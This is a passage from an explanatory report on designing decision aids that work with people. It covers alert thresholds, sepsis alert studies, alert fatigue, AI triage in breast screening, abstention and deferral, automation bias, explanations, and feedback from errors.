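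a − λ ÷ (1 + β).

If a person is always right but loses half a point on each case she solves, the cutoff is 75% when a wrong decision loses 1 point and 95% when it loses 9.

When the model's confidence is below the cutoff, its accuracy makes no difference because the user ignores its answer. Suppose a wrong decision loses 1 point, and two models each rate 100 cases with accurate confidence figures.

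| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rated at 90% confidence | 60 | 70 |
| Other cases | 40, at 70% | 30, at 50% |
| Answers right | 82 | 78 |
| Points from accepted answers | 54 − 6 = 48 | 63 − 7 = 56 |
| Points from cases she solves | 20 | 15 |
| Team total | 68 | 71 |

Model B is less accurate, but its extra errors are on cases the person solves anyway, and it saves her work on ten other cases.

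Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's points instead of minimising the ordinary training loss. On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, this made a linear model 16 percentage points less accurate but raised the team's score by 0.165 points per case. On four real datasets from lending, criminal justice and medicine, the gains ranged from nothing to 0.018 points per case, averaged over 150 runs. The researchers could not tell whether these gains were small because training got stuck or because there was little to gain on those datasets. Training could have got stuck because each run started from the most accurate model and the new loss is flat wherever the person would solve the case herself.

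The experiments used a simulated user who was equally accurate on every case and treated the model's confidence figures as correct. When mistakes were very costly, the team with the most accurate model sometimes scored lower than the user would have alone. A rational user with accurate confidence figures could not do worse than by solving every case alone, so the model was probably overconfident.

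The argument is sound, but these results give a designer little reason to replace ordinary training. They do suggest judging a model by its errors on cases that nobody will check. For a screening aid, those errors are the misses among unflagged cases and the false alarms that staff accept without checking.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of American hospitals watch for it with the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

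The first version, released in 2018, did worse in use than its maker had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three independent studies and reports an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own patients. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis. The researchers compared the sites at the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

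| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true alert, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per true alert, sepsis later in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

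The second version beat the first at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to reach the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The model had not been tuned locally, and it ran silently, so its alerts could not have influenced treatment. At a threshold of 25, it caught 62% of sepsis cases. When flags were counted once per stay, 14.5% were right, or about six false alarms for each correct flag. When they were counted hour by hour and sepsis had to appear within eight hours, 4% were right, or 24 false alarms for each correct flag.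 The AUROC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by hour.

The hourly count is more useful for predicting compliance when staff receive repeated alerts about the same patient. The count per stay suits a list that someone reviews once per patient. A hospital would badly underestimate the burden on staff if it chose its threshold from the figures per stay and then sent an alert at every high score.

### Alert fatigue

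Neither evaluation measured how clinicians responded. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes alert fatigue as clinicians overriding more alerts and shifting from careful analysis to quick judgement. It cites a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and the number of alerts may not be the cause, because busier wards may differ in other ways.

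Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. Clinicians may have too much to process, including the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they may become desensitised by repeated alerts. Designers would need to reduce clinicians' total work to address overload, but could address desensitisation by repeating alerts less often.

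Clinicians sometimes ignore alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Those interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed alerts when they disagreed with them, were busy with urgent care, were not treating the patient, or had colleagues already evaluating the patient for sepsis. A higher threshold would not necessarily solve the last two problems, which depend on who receives the alert and when.

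Some evidence also favours tolerating false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms per miss improved both accuracy and performance on a simultaneous task, and concludes that miss-prone systems are harmful enough to justify more false alarms. But the ratio at the Boston hospitals was much higher, at nearly ten to one even when counted once per stay.

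### Graded alerts and other remedies

A graded alert uses more than one threshold. In the 1,000-case example, the 65 highest-scoring cases could trigger an immediate alert, while the next 150 go on a list that someone reads once a shift. Only 3 of those 150 (2%) would be real cases, which is no better than picking cases at random. Few people would tolerate being interrupted for cases this weak, and mixing them with the stronger ones makes the low threshold's flags unreliable.

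Grading also gives the reviewer more information than a simple flag, but this benefit is small. By Meyer and Kuchar's formulas, a person and an aid that are each right 69% of the time could together reach 76% if the person saw the aid's exact score and used it perfectly, compared with 74% from a flag. A stronger argument for grading is that it may help keep reviewers complying with the most urgent alerts. According to the review of prescribing and nursing alerts, graded systems have proved feasible in single-site studies, which is weak evidence that they reduce harm.

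Thresholds can also differ by urgency. The sepsis model scores a patient again after 15 minutes, so a patient who triggers no alert now may still trigger one later. The threshold for an interrupting alert should therefore depend on the harm from waiting for the next score or ward round, which is usually much less than the harm from missing sepsis altogether. A low threshold makes more sense for a watchlist, which Wong and colleagues suggest for the alerts that need only 4 to 8 checks per true case.

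An alert budget fixes the number of alerts per shift and assigns them to the highest-scoring cases. On an average day, a budget of 65 alerts per 1,000 cases has the same effect as the high threshold. But on a day with many sick patients, when missed cases do the most damage, it leaves cases unflagged that would normally trigger an alert. A designer who uses a budget should therefore let cases with very high scores trigger alerts even after the budget is used up.

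A cruder way to limit alerts is to silence further ones about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that eight hours of silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues tested the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The AUROC probably exaggerates the harm, since a nurse who has just checked a patient may watch that patient more closely afterward. A safer rule would let an alert through during the silent period if the patient's score rises sharply.

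Designers can keep the low threshold and add a second, confirming test that filters the flags before they reach the person who decides. Wong and colleagues mention bedside screening by nurses and team huddles. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studies such a system in two children's emergency departments, where an alert to the nurse leads clinicians to call a huddle. If the confirming test is right in 90% of cases with the condition and 90% of those without it, the low threshold's 215 flags fall to about 37, of which 17 are correct.

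The table compares these arrangements in the 1,000-case example. The compliance figures are assumptions, including 50% for the list.

| Arrangement | Immediate alerts to the decision-maker | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 70% compliance | 215 | 13.3 |
| High threshold or a budget of 65, 90% compliance | 65 | 14.4 |
| Graded: 65 alerts at 90%, a list of 150 at 50% | 65 | 15.9 |
| Low threshold with a confirming test, 90% compliance | 37 | 15.4 |

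The confirming test does well here partly because the example assumes that its errors are unrelated to the aid's. A nurse who looks at the same heart rate and temperature that raised the score will tend to misjudge the same patients as the aid. Nurses also have to carry out 215 tests, and if they skipped 30% of them, the cases found would drop to 10.8, the lowest of any arrangement. The method works best when the confirming test is quick or automatic and uses new information, such as a blood result that the model did not have.

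Some products let the user set the threshold. Meyer and Sheridan point out in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that this helps only if users have the relevant information and can adjust the setting correctly. A nurse experiences every false alarm but may never hear about the patients the aid missed, so she is likely to set the threshold too high.

### Measuring compliance before fixing the threshold

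Running the aid silently, as the Boston hospitals did, shows how many flags each threshold would produce and how many would be right. An organisation has to show people some flags to find out what they do with them. It can try two or more thresholds in different wards or weeks, preferably assigned at random, and continue until people are used to the flags. For each flag it should record whether anyone checked the case, how long that took, and whether the condition was present.

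The share of flags that staff act on is a poor measure by itself. If clinicians examine all 215 patients flagged at the low threshold, then treat the 19 real cases and 20 of the others, they have treated only 18% of the flagged patients. That looks like serious alert fatigue, although they checked every flag and missed none of the real cases the aid found. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also warns against equating overrides with fatigue, and recommends monitoring response times, the reasons for overrides and later safety outcomes as well.

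The designer needs the share of correct flags that led to a proper check for the break-even calculation. Flags about patients staff were already evaluating belong in a separate count, because acting on them would have achieved nothing.

Measuring compliance takes many cases because correct flags are rare. The low threshold produces only 19 per 1,000 cases, so a measured compliance of 76% could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. The organisation would need about 280 correct flags, or nearly 15,000 cases, to estimate compliance to within 5 points, and 3,700 cases to estimate it to within 10. A small pilot can therefore detect a collapse in compliance, but it can't distinguish 70% from 80%, and in this example that difference determines which threshold finds more cases.

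The definition of a correct flag can also hide the problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If everyone ignored a correct flag and the patient never received that treatment, the flag would count as a false alarm, and measured compliance would be too high. The organisation can correct for this by having doctors who cannot see the scores review a random sample of ignored flags, and by counting the real cases they find as failures of compliance.

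## Choosing what the aid shows and when it stays silent

Besides setting a threshold, the designer has to decide whether people see the output before or after judging a case, and whether anyone reviews the cases the aid doesn't flag. These choices affect which errors the person and the aid can correct together and which they are likely to add.

### The roles an aid can take

| Role | Errors it can correct | Errors it can introduce | Costs that favour it |
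|---|---|---|---|
| Shown with the case | The person's misses and false alarms | Any error of the aid that she copies | Both errors matter, and there is time for only one look at each case |
| Second reader of every case | Her misses | False alarms | A miss costs far more than a false alarm |
| Second reader of the cases she flagged | Her false alarms | Misses | Acting on a false alarm does serious harm |
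| Triage | Misses due to delay or hurried reading | Misses in low-scoring cases, which get less attention | Readers' time is scarce |
| Ruling out cases that nobody then reads | False alarms that people would have raised in those cases | Misses that no person can catch | Reading is expensive, and almost all of these cases are harmless |
| Abstaining on doubtful cases | Errors she would have copied | Errors that a correct output would have prevented | She is better than the aid on those cases and has time for them |

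An aid shown with the case can draw attention to something the person would have overlooked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it, and the gain was mostly in small adenomas. But people may get worse at searching on their own. In another study in the review, doctors working without such software found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before it came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

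The effect of a second reader depends on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose a radiologist and an aid each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and their errors are independent. If a flag from either is enough to recall the patient, they catch 96% of cases and the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, but they catch only 64% of cases. When their errors overlap, both rules change these rates less.

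### Second reading in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have tested several of these roles on a large scale. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and hold a consensus meeting if necessary. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that this means interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while radiologists are in short supply. An aid could therefore replace one reader or be added as a third.

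*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which the radiologists could not see the aid's results. Any mammogram that the aid scored above a set level went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. In data on 58,344 women, one radiologist plus the aid found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. Because the radiologists judged every image without the aid's output, they could not copy its errors. The aid's false alarms still took up time at the consensus meeting, where people could reject them.

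An aid can also check women whom radiologists have already decided to recall. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested this on old records of 2,257 recalled examinations. Cancelling the recall of every lesion that scored below 1 on a scale from 0 to 95 would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms but also cut sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. The study's figures imply that about 607 women would have avoided a needless recall and 17 more cancers would have been missed, or about 36 false alarms avoided per additional miss. A programme that considers a missed cancer more than 36 times as bad as a needless recall should not use the aid this way, even at such a low cutoff.

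### Triage in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with an aid. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

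The aid gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, which made up about 90% of the total. The radiologists saw the scores, and for examinations scoring 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

| | Reading with the aid | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
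| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers are cancers that screening failed to detect and that are found before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the best available count of harmful misses. The trial aimed to show that the aid did not raise their rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate with the aid was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results rule out an increase of more than 18% but do not establish a decrease.

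Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. Sensitivity calculated this way can rise because screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers barely fall. The aid's group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so most of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for at least two years under standard reading. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women received treatment they did not need.

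According to Lund University, where the trial's leaders work, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but some small invasive tumours grow too slowly to cause harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

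In MASAI, the aid decided how many radiologists read each examination and also showed them its scores and marks during the reading. The trial can't show which of these produced the extra detections, so a clinic that adopted the triage without the marks might not get the same result. MASAI compared the aid with double reading, so the savings are irrelevant to countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram.

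Results from other countries are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the detection rate in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after the programme introduced an aid, while the false-alarm rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with an aid and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was nearly the same. Neither study assigned women at random.

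### Cases that nobody reads

A programme could save more time if no radiologist read the lowest-scoring examinations at all. This pays only if the reading costs more than the misses it would have prevented:

cost of one reading > share of these cases with the condition × chance that a reader would find it × cost of a miss.

If a missed cancer is as bad as 2,000 readings and a radiologist would find 75% of the cancers, the unread group must contain fewer than one cancer per 1,500 women. In MASAI's standard group, detected and interval cancers together came to about one per 150 women, so the unread group's risk would have to be below about a tenth of the average. Even a test sample with no cancers would need about 4,500 women to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,500.

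Some aids already work without a specialist checking their results. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Among 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 10% of those screened had retinopathy, the system would clear about 829 of every 1,000 people, including about 13 who had the disease. A clinic whose specialists already examine everyone might find that unacceptable, but the case for the system is much stronger where people would otherwise get no eye examination.

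### Abstention and learning to defer

An aid that abstains gives no output on some cases and leaves them to the person. Abstention is meant to suggest nothing about whether the condition is present, whereas silence below a threshold suggests that it is probably absent.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the idea of abstention to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence in its best answer falls below a set level. Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person would do. Mao treats abstention as the special case with a single expert and the same cost for every case handed over.

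Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, define the loss for any number of experts, which can be people or models. Choosing expert k on a case costs

c_k = (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β_k,

where β_k is the cost of consulting that expert. The deferral rule tries to choose the expert with the lowest expected cost. A designer can replace the 1 with the cost of the particular error. With one aid and one person, the costs become:

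- aid decides: cost of the aid's error, if any;
- person decides: cost of her error, if any, plus β.

In this example, a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 20 and a consultation costs 0.2. When the aid decides alone, it flags every case in which the probability of the condition is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The person's error rate below is the same for cases with and without the condition.

| Probability of the condition | Person's error rate | Expected cost if the aid decides | Expected cost if the person decides | Cheaper choice |
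|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.32 | Aid |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.49 | Person |
| 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 1.25 | Aid |
| 10% | 50% | 0.90 | 1.65 | Aid |

For the 10% case with a careful person, the aid would flag, and the flag would be wrong nine times in ten, for an expected cost of 0.9. The person's expected cost is 0.2 for misses (0.1 × 0.1 × 20), 0.09 for false alarms (0.1 × 0.9) and 0.2 for the consultation, or 0.49 in total.

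If the person has a 10% error rate, she should decide when the probability is between about 1.7% and 24%. A rule that abstained around 50%, where the prediction is least certain, would defer the wrong cases. When misses are this harmful, the aid should clearly flag a case at 50%, because the person's occasional misses would do more harm than the aid's false alarms. If the consultation cost were more than about 0.76, no case would be worth deferring. The last row shows why her accuracy on the particular type of case matters, since she would do worse than the aid on a case that is difficult for it.

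When one expert is best for most cases, a deferral rule trained in the usual way tends to send nearly everything to that expert and neglect specialists who are better on a few cases. A hospital using such a rule might send every scan to the general radiologist, including the few that need a neuroradiologist. Cortes and colleagues address this problem with MILD, a method that gives each expert its own margin, the amount by which its score should beat the others in training, so that rarely needed experts are not overlooked. MILD improved on an earlier method in image classification, and in a test of routing questions among language models it made more use of small, cheap ones.

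The "imbalanced settings" in the paper's title concern experts, not rare conditions, which is what the phrase usually means in work on screening. All the experts in the experiments were fixed models, so the results don't show how the method would work with people.

### Training a model to complement people

Developers can train the model and the rule for when to defer to a person together, instead of fixing the model first. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) does this with a loss that averages the person's and the model's answers, weighted by the chance of consulting the person, and adds the cost of consulting her. As with Bansal and colleagues' loss, the model's answers hardly affect the loss on cases that go to the person, so training concentrates on the cases the model will handle alone.

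They tested the idea on classifying galaxies and on finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Joint training cut the total loss by 21% to 73% for the simplest galaxy models, but by only about 2% for the larger cancer models. When they counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the reduction in the cancer task rose to as much as 10%. When a model is limited or error costs are unequal, training has to prioritize avoiding some errors over others, so knowing what the person can do helps more.

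In the cancer data, over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. The jointly trained model did worse than the separately trained one on slides where the pathologists were almost always right. However, the group contained only about 13 of the dataset's 127 slides.

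Wilder and colleagues used real people's answers instead of a simulated user, but those people had answered beforehand, without any aid. The calculation assumes that a person who receives a deferred case will answer as she would have if the aid did not exist.

### What clinicians did when the aid withheld its output

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians decided how to treat patients in 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, each presented as a written case history with a chest X-ray. The three common causes of the condition are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. A patient can have any combination of them.

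Each clinician saw nine patients, the first three without an aid. For the other six, a model gave each of the three causes a score from 0 to 100. Three of these six patients had at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the marked predictions, but still saw the rest. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could have gone either way and that they should judge the condition themselves.

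The results cover only the marked predictions, and the unaided column gives clinicians' decisions on the same kind of prediction.

| | No aid | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate (treating without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Miss rate (not treating the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians made more false alarms and more misses when they saw wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions returned the false-alarm rate to its unaided level, but the miss rate stayed as high as when clinicians saw them. Accuracy partly recovered, and the remaining gap from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant.

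A simulation would have used the clinicians' unaided answers for the withheld predictions, and so predicted 31% misses instead of the actual 42%. Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and there are 100 decisions where the condition is present and 100 where it is absent. The predicted cost would be 31 × 20 + 40 = 660, but the actual cost would be 42 × 20 + 41 = 881, about the same as the 875 for showing the wrong predictions. If a false alarm were as bad as a miss, withholding the wrong predictions would clearly be better than showing them (83 against 96). Jabbour and colleagues argue that undertreatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure.

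They suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding, or that the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely causes. Both explanations apply only to an aid that withholds part of its output. In an earlier wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues, people saw either all of the aid's output or none, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A designer might therefore hide all three scores when one is doubtful, which would also hide two useful ones, or require a separate answer for each withheld condition. This study provides no evidence for either remedy.

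Prior experience with such tools may matter too. When predictions were withheld, the miss rate was 13 percentage points above the unaided level among clinicians who had never used them in their practice, and 2 points above it among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians and more men. Teaching users about an aid could help, but the study did not test any training beyond the short introduction.

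The abstention was also better than any hospital could achieve. The researchers built it from the patients' known diagnoses, so it withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct. A working aid would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more of the right ones. This design suited isolating clinicians' reactions, but the 55% accuracy probably overstates how well abstention would work in a hospital.

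The main weakness is that clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from the unaided column. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those two groups. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 53% for the miss rate when predictions were withheld.

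### Explanations and more detailed advice

A designer can show more of the aid's reasoning instead of hiding doubtful outputs, in the hope that people will spot the errors. To judge whether this works, an evaluator has to measure separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. If people just agree with the aid more often, their accuracy rises whenever the aid is more accurate than they are, even though they catch fewer of its errors.

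In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. A language model gave overall advice based on photographs and specifications, and was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, and some saw written explanations.

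| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments added | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Each addition made people agree with the aid more. People rejected wrong advice significantly less often when they saw the separate assessments. They also rejected it less often when they saw explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. Decisions improved overall with explanations, but every group would have done better by copying the aid.

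The separate assessments misled people. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed, but participants followed it more when they saw agreement and didn't become more careful when they saw disagreement. In ordinary use, agreement may be a real sign of accuracy, so a designer should check whether it is on local data before displaying agreement to users.

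Three small studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an explanation's effect depends on whether people can check it. In the first, 27 participants solved visual pattern puzzles in stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the aid's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their answers.

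The second study used similar puzzles, with 20 people in each group and an aid that was right 60% of the time. When the aid was wrong, people who saw explanations written by a language model rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time. Those who saw the model's probability for each possible answer did so 37.5% of the time. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

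The third study used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and explanations helped participants both when the aid was right and when it was wrong. Participants who saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the aid's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. They answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, while the aid scored 60%. People can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the text, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. The evidence on error recovery is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, and each group again had only 20 people.

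A more radical proposal is to stop showing people the aid's conclusion. In *Beyond End Predictions* (2022), Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that conclusions shift people's attention from the case to the aid and prevent them from learning. They propose showing information relevant to the decision instead, chosen after studying what the people doing the work find difficult. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment. In the pattern puzzles, nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the aid's answer, so hiding it could lose that benefit. The proposal seems most promising where people have the skill to use the information and the aid's wrong conclusions would do serious harm.

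### Deciding before seeing the aid's answer

Another way to limit copying is to make people record their own decision before they see the aid's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing aids to make people think before accepting advice. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of earlier research, cognitive forcing reduces excessive reliance but takes more effort.

In Cohen and colleagues' first study, everyone answered before seeing the aid's answer. When the aid disagreed, each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching by about 42%. This reluctance to switch helps when the first answer is right, but it also keeps a confidently wrong person from accepting a correction. After seeing the aid's answer, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, although the researchers had told them the aid was right about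 76% of the time. The study had no comparison group that saw the aid's answer from the start, so it can't show how much of this gap came from having to answer first.

The time this takes is easier to predict. In the earlier 1,000-case example, a reviewer who looks only at flagged cases examines 116. If she has to judge every case before seeing whether the aid flagged it, she examines all 1,000 and then goes back to those where her judgement differs from the aid's output. Asking for a first judgement only on flagged cases takes less time, but she then knows each case was flagged before she judges it, and the cases the aid missed still go unexamined.

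A first judgement on every case is therefore easiest to justify when people already read every case, as in breast screening, and when a miss by both the person and the aid would have serious consequences. It also gives the organisation a record of what each person would have decided alone. If staff time is the main constraint, the organisation could ask for a first judgement on a random sample of cases, which would provide some of that record without slowing down every case.

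## What research on learning from errors says about feedback

A record of someone's first judgement can also help her improve, provided she later learns the correct answer for the case. Psychologists call this information outcome feedback. Most studies of learning from errors used classrooms, quizzes and software courses, so applying their findings to radiologists or baggage screeners requires some inference.

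### Errors people were sure about

Early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner and Albert Bandura thought that making errors harmed learning. *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that later experiments mostly contradicted this view. A wrong guess usually helps people remember the right answer, as long as they then see it. If nobody corrects them, they rarely get the question right on a second test.

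Janet Metcalfe's earlier review, *Learning from errors* (2017), adds that people more readily correct errors they made with confidence, a pattern called the hypercorrection effect.

An experiment in *Memory and truth* measured whether people are more likely to replace errors they were more confident in. Participants answered questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then saw an answer to learn, which was true for some questions and false for others, and later had to produce it. For each participant, the researchers compared pairs of errors that differed in confidence, where the participant later produced the feedback answer for only one of the two. Their measure, gamma, is 1 if the more confident error was always the one replaced, and 0 if confidence made no difference. With true feedback, gamma averaged 0.26 across 24 participants, which means they replaced the more confident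 error in about 63% of such pairs.

When people's first answer was wrong and the feedback was false, they also tended to learn the false replacement more often if they had been confident (gamma = 0.40, meaning confidence and learning went together in about 70% of pairs). When the first answer was right and the feedback false, confidence made no clear difference (gamma = 0.09). But the 0.09 figure came from only 16 people, and the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant. The test also measured whether people could produce an answer, which they may not have believed.

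Even so, the result is a reason for caution about feedback based on unreliable records. For example, if feedback relied on Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis, a nurse who ignored a correct flag could wrongly learn that it was a false alarm.

Surprise may explain part of the hypercorrection effect, since people pay more attention to a correction they did not expect. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where a correction is easier to remember.

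In Cohen and colleagues' pattern puzzles, confident people were less likely to switch to the aid's answer. This seems to conflict with the effect, but an aid's answer may be wrong, so a confident person has some reason to reject it. Outcome feedback shows which answer was correct. An aid's conflicting answer therefore can't replace outcome feedback.

### Discussing errors in a classroom

In their own study, Metcalfe and colleagues tested teaching based on errors with 177 pupils at a New York City school who were preparing for a state algebra exam. Each pupil attended 16 after-school sessions, eight for each of two teaching methods. In explicit instruction, teachers taught the material in all eight sessions. In learning from errors, pupils took a short test without any teaching, and the next day their teacher received a profile of the group's errors and spent the session on them. Pupils completed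 four of these two-session cycles. One method covered algebra questions and the other functions, and the four teachers swapped methods in the second year.

| | Explicit instruction | Learning from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 8 | 8 |
| Hours of teaching | 6 | 3 |
| Gain in exam score (percentage points) | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Gain per hour of teaching | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The difference in total gain was not statistically significant. Pupils gained more per hour of teaching when they learned from errors, but they attended eight sessions either way, so the method saved only the teachers' time. A hospital could benefit if it has too few senior doctors to teach, but much less if its trainees are short of time.

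The benefit also depended on the teacher. The teachers with the best and worst results both concentrated on the questions their pupils most often got wrong, so choosing the right errors was not enough. Video recordings showed that the most successful teacher spent much of the time discussing with pupils why they had gone wrong, while the least successful mostly explained how to get the right answer, often by lecturing. Across all the pupils, more time spent discussing the reasons for a pupil's own errors was linked to more learning. Discussing only the correct solution was not linked to learning, and lecturing was linked to less.

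This analysis was exploratory, with only four teachers, and nobody assigned them a teaching style. Metcalfe and colleagues doubt that the successful teachers were simply better, because all four had similar results with explicit instruction. Problem difficulty could still explain part of the pattern, since teachers may lecture longer on the problems pupils find hardest.

### Encouraging people to make errors

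Error management training goes further by deliberately leading trainees to make errors. Trainees learning to use software, for example, get basic information about it and then work on difficult tasks without being told how to solve them. The trainer encourages them with statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!"

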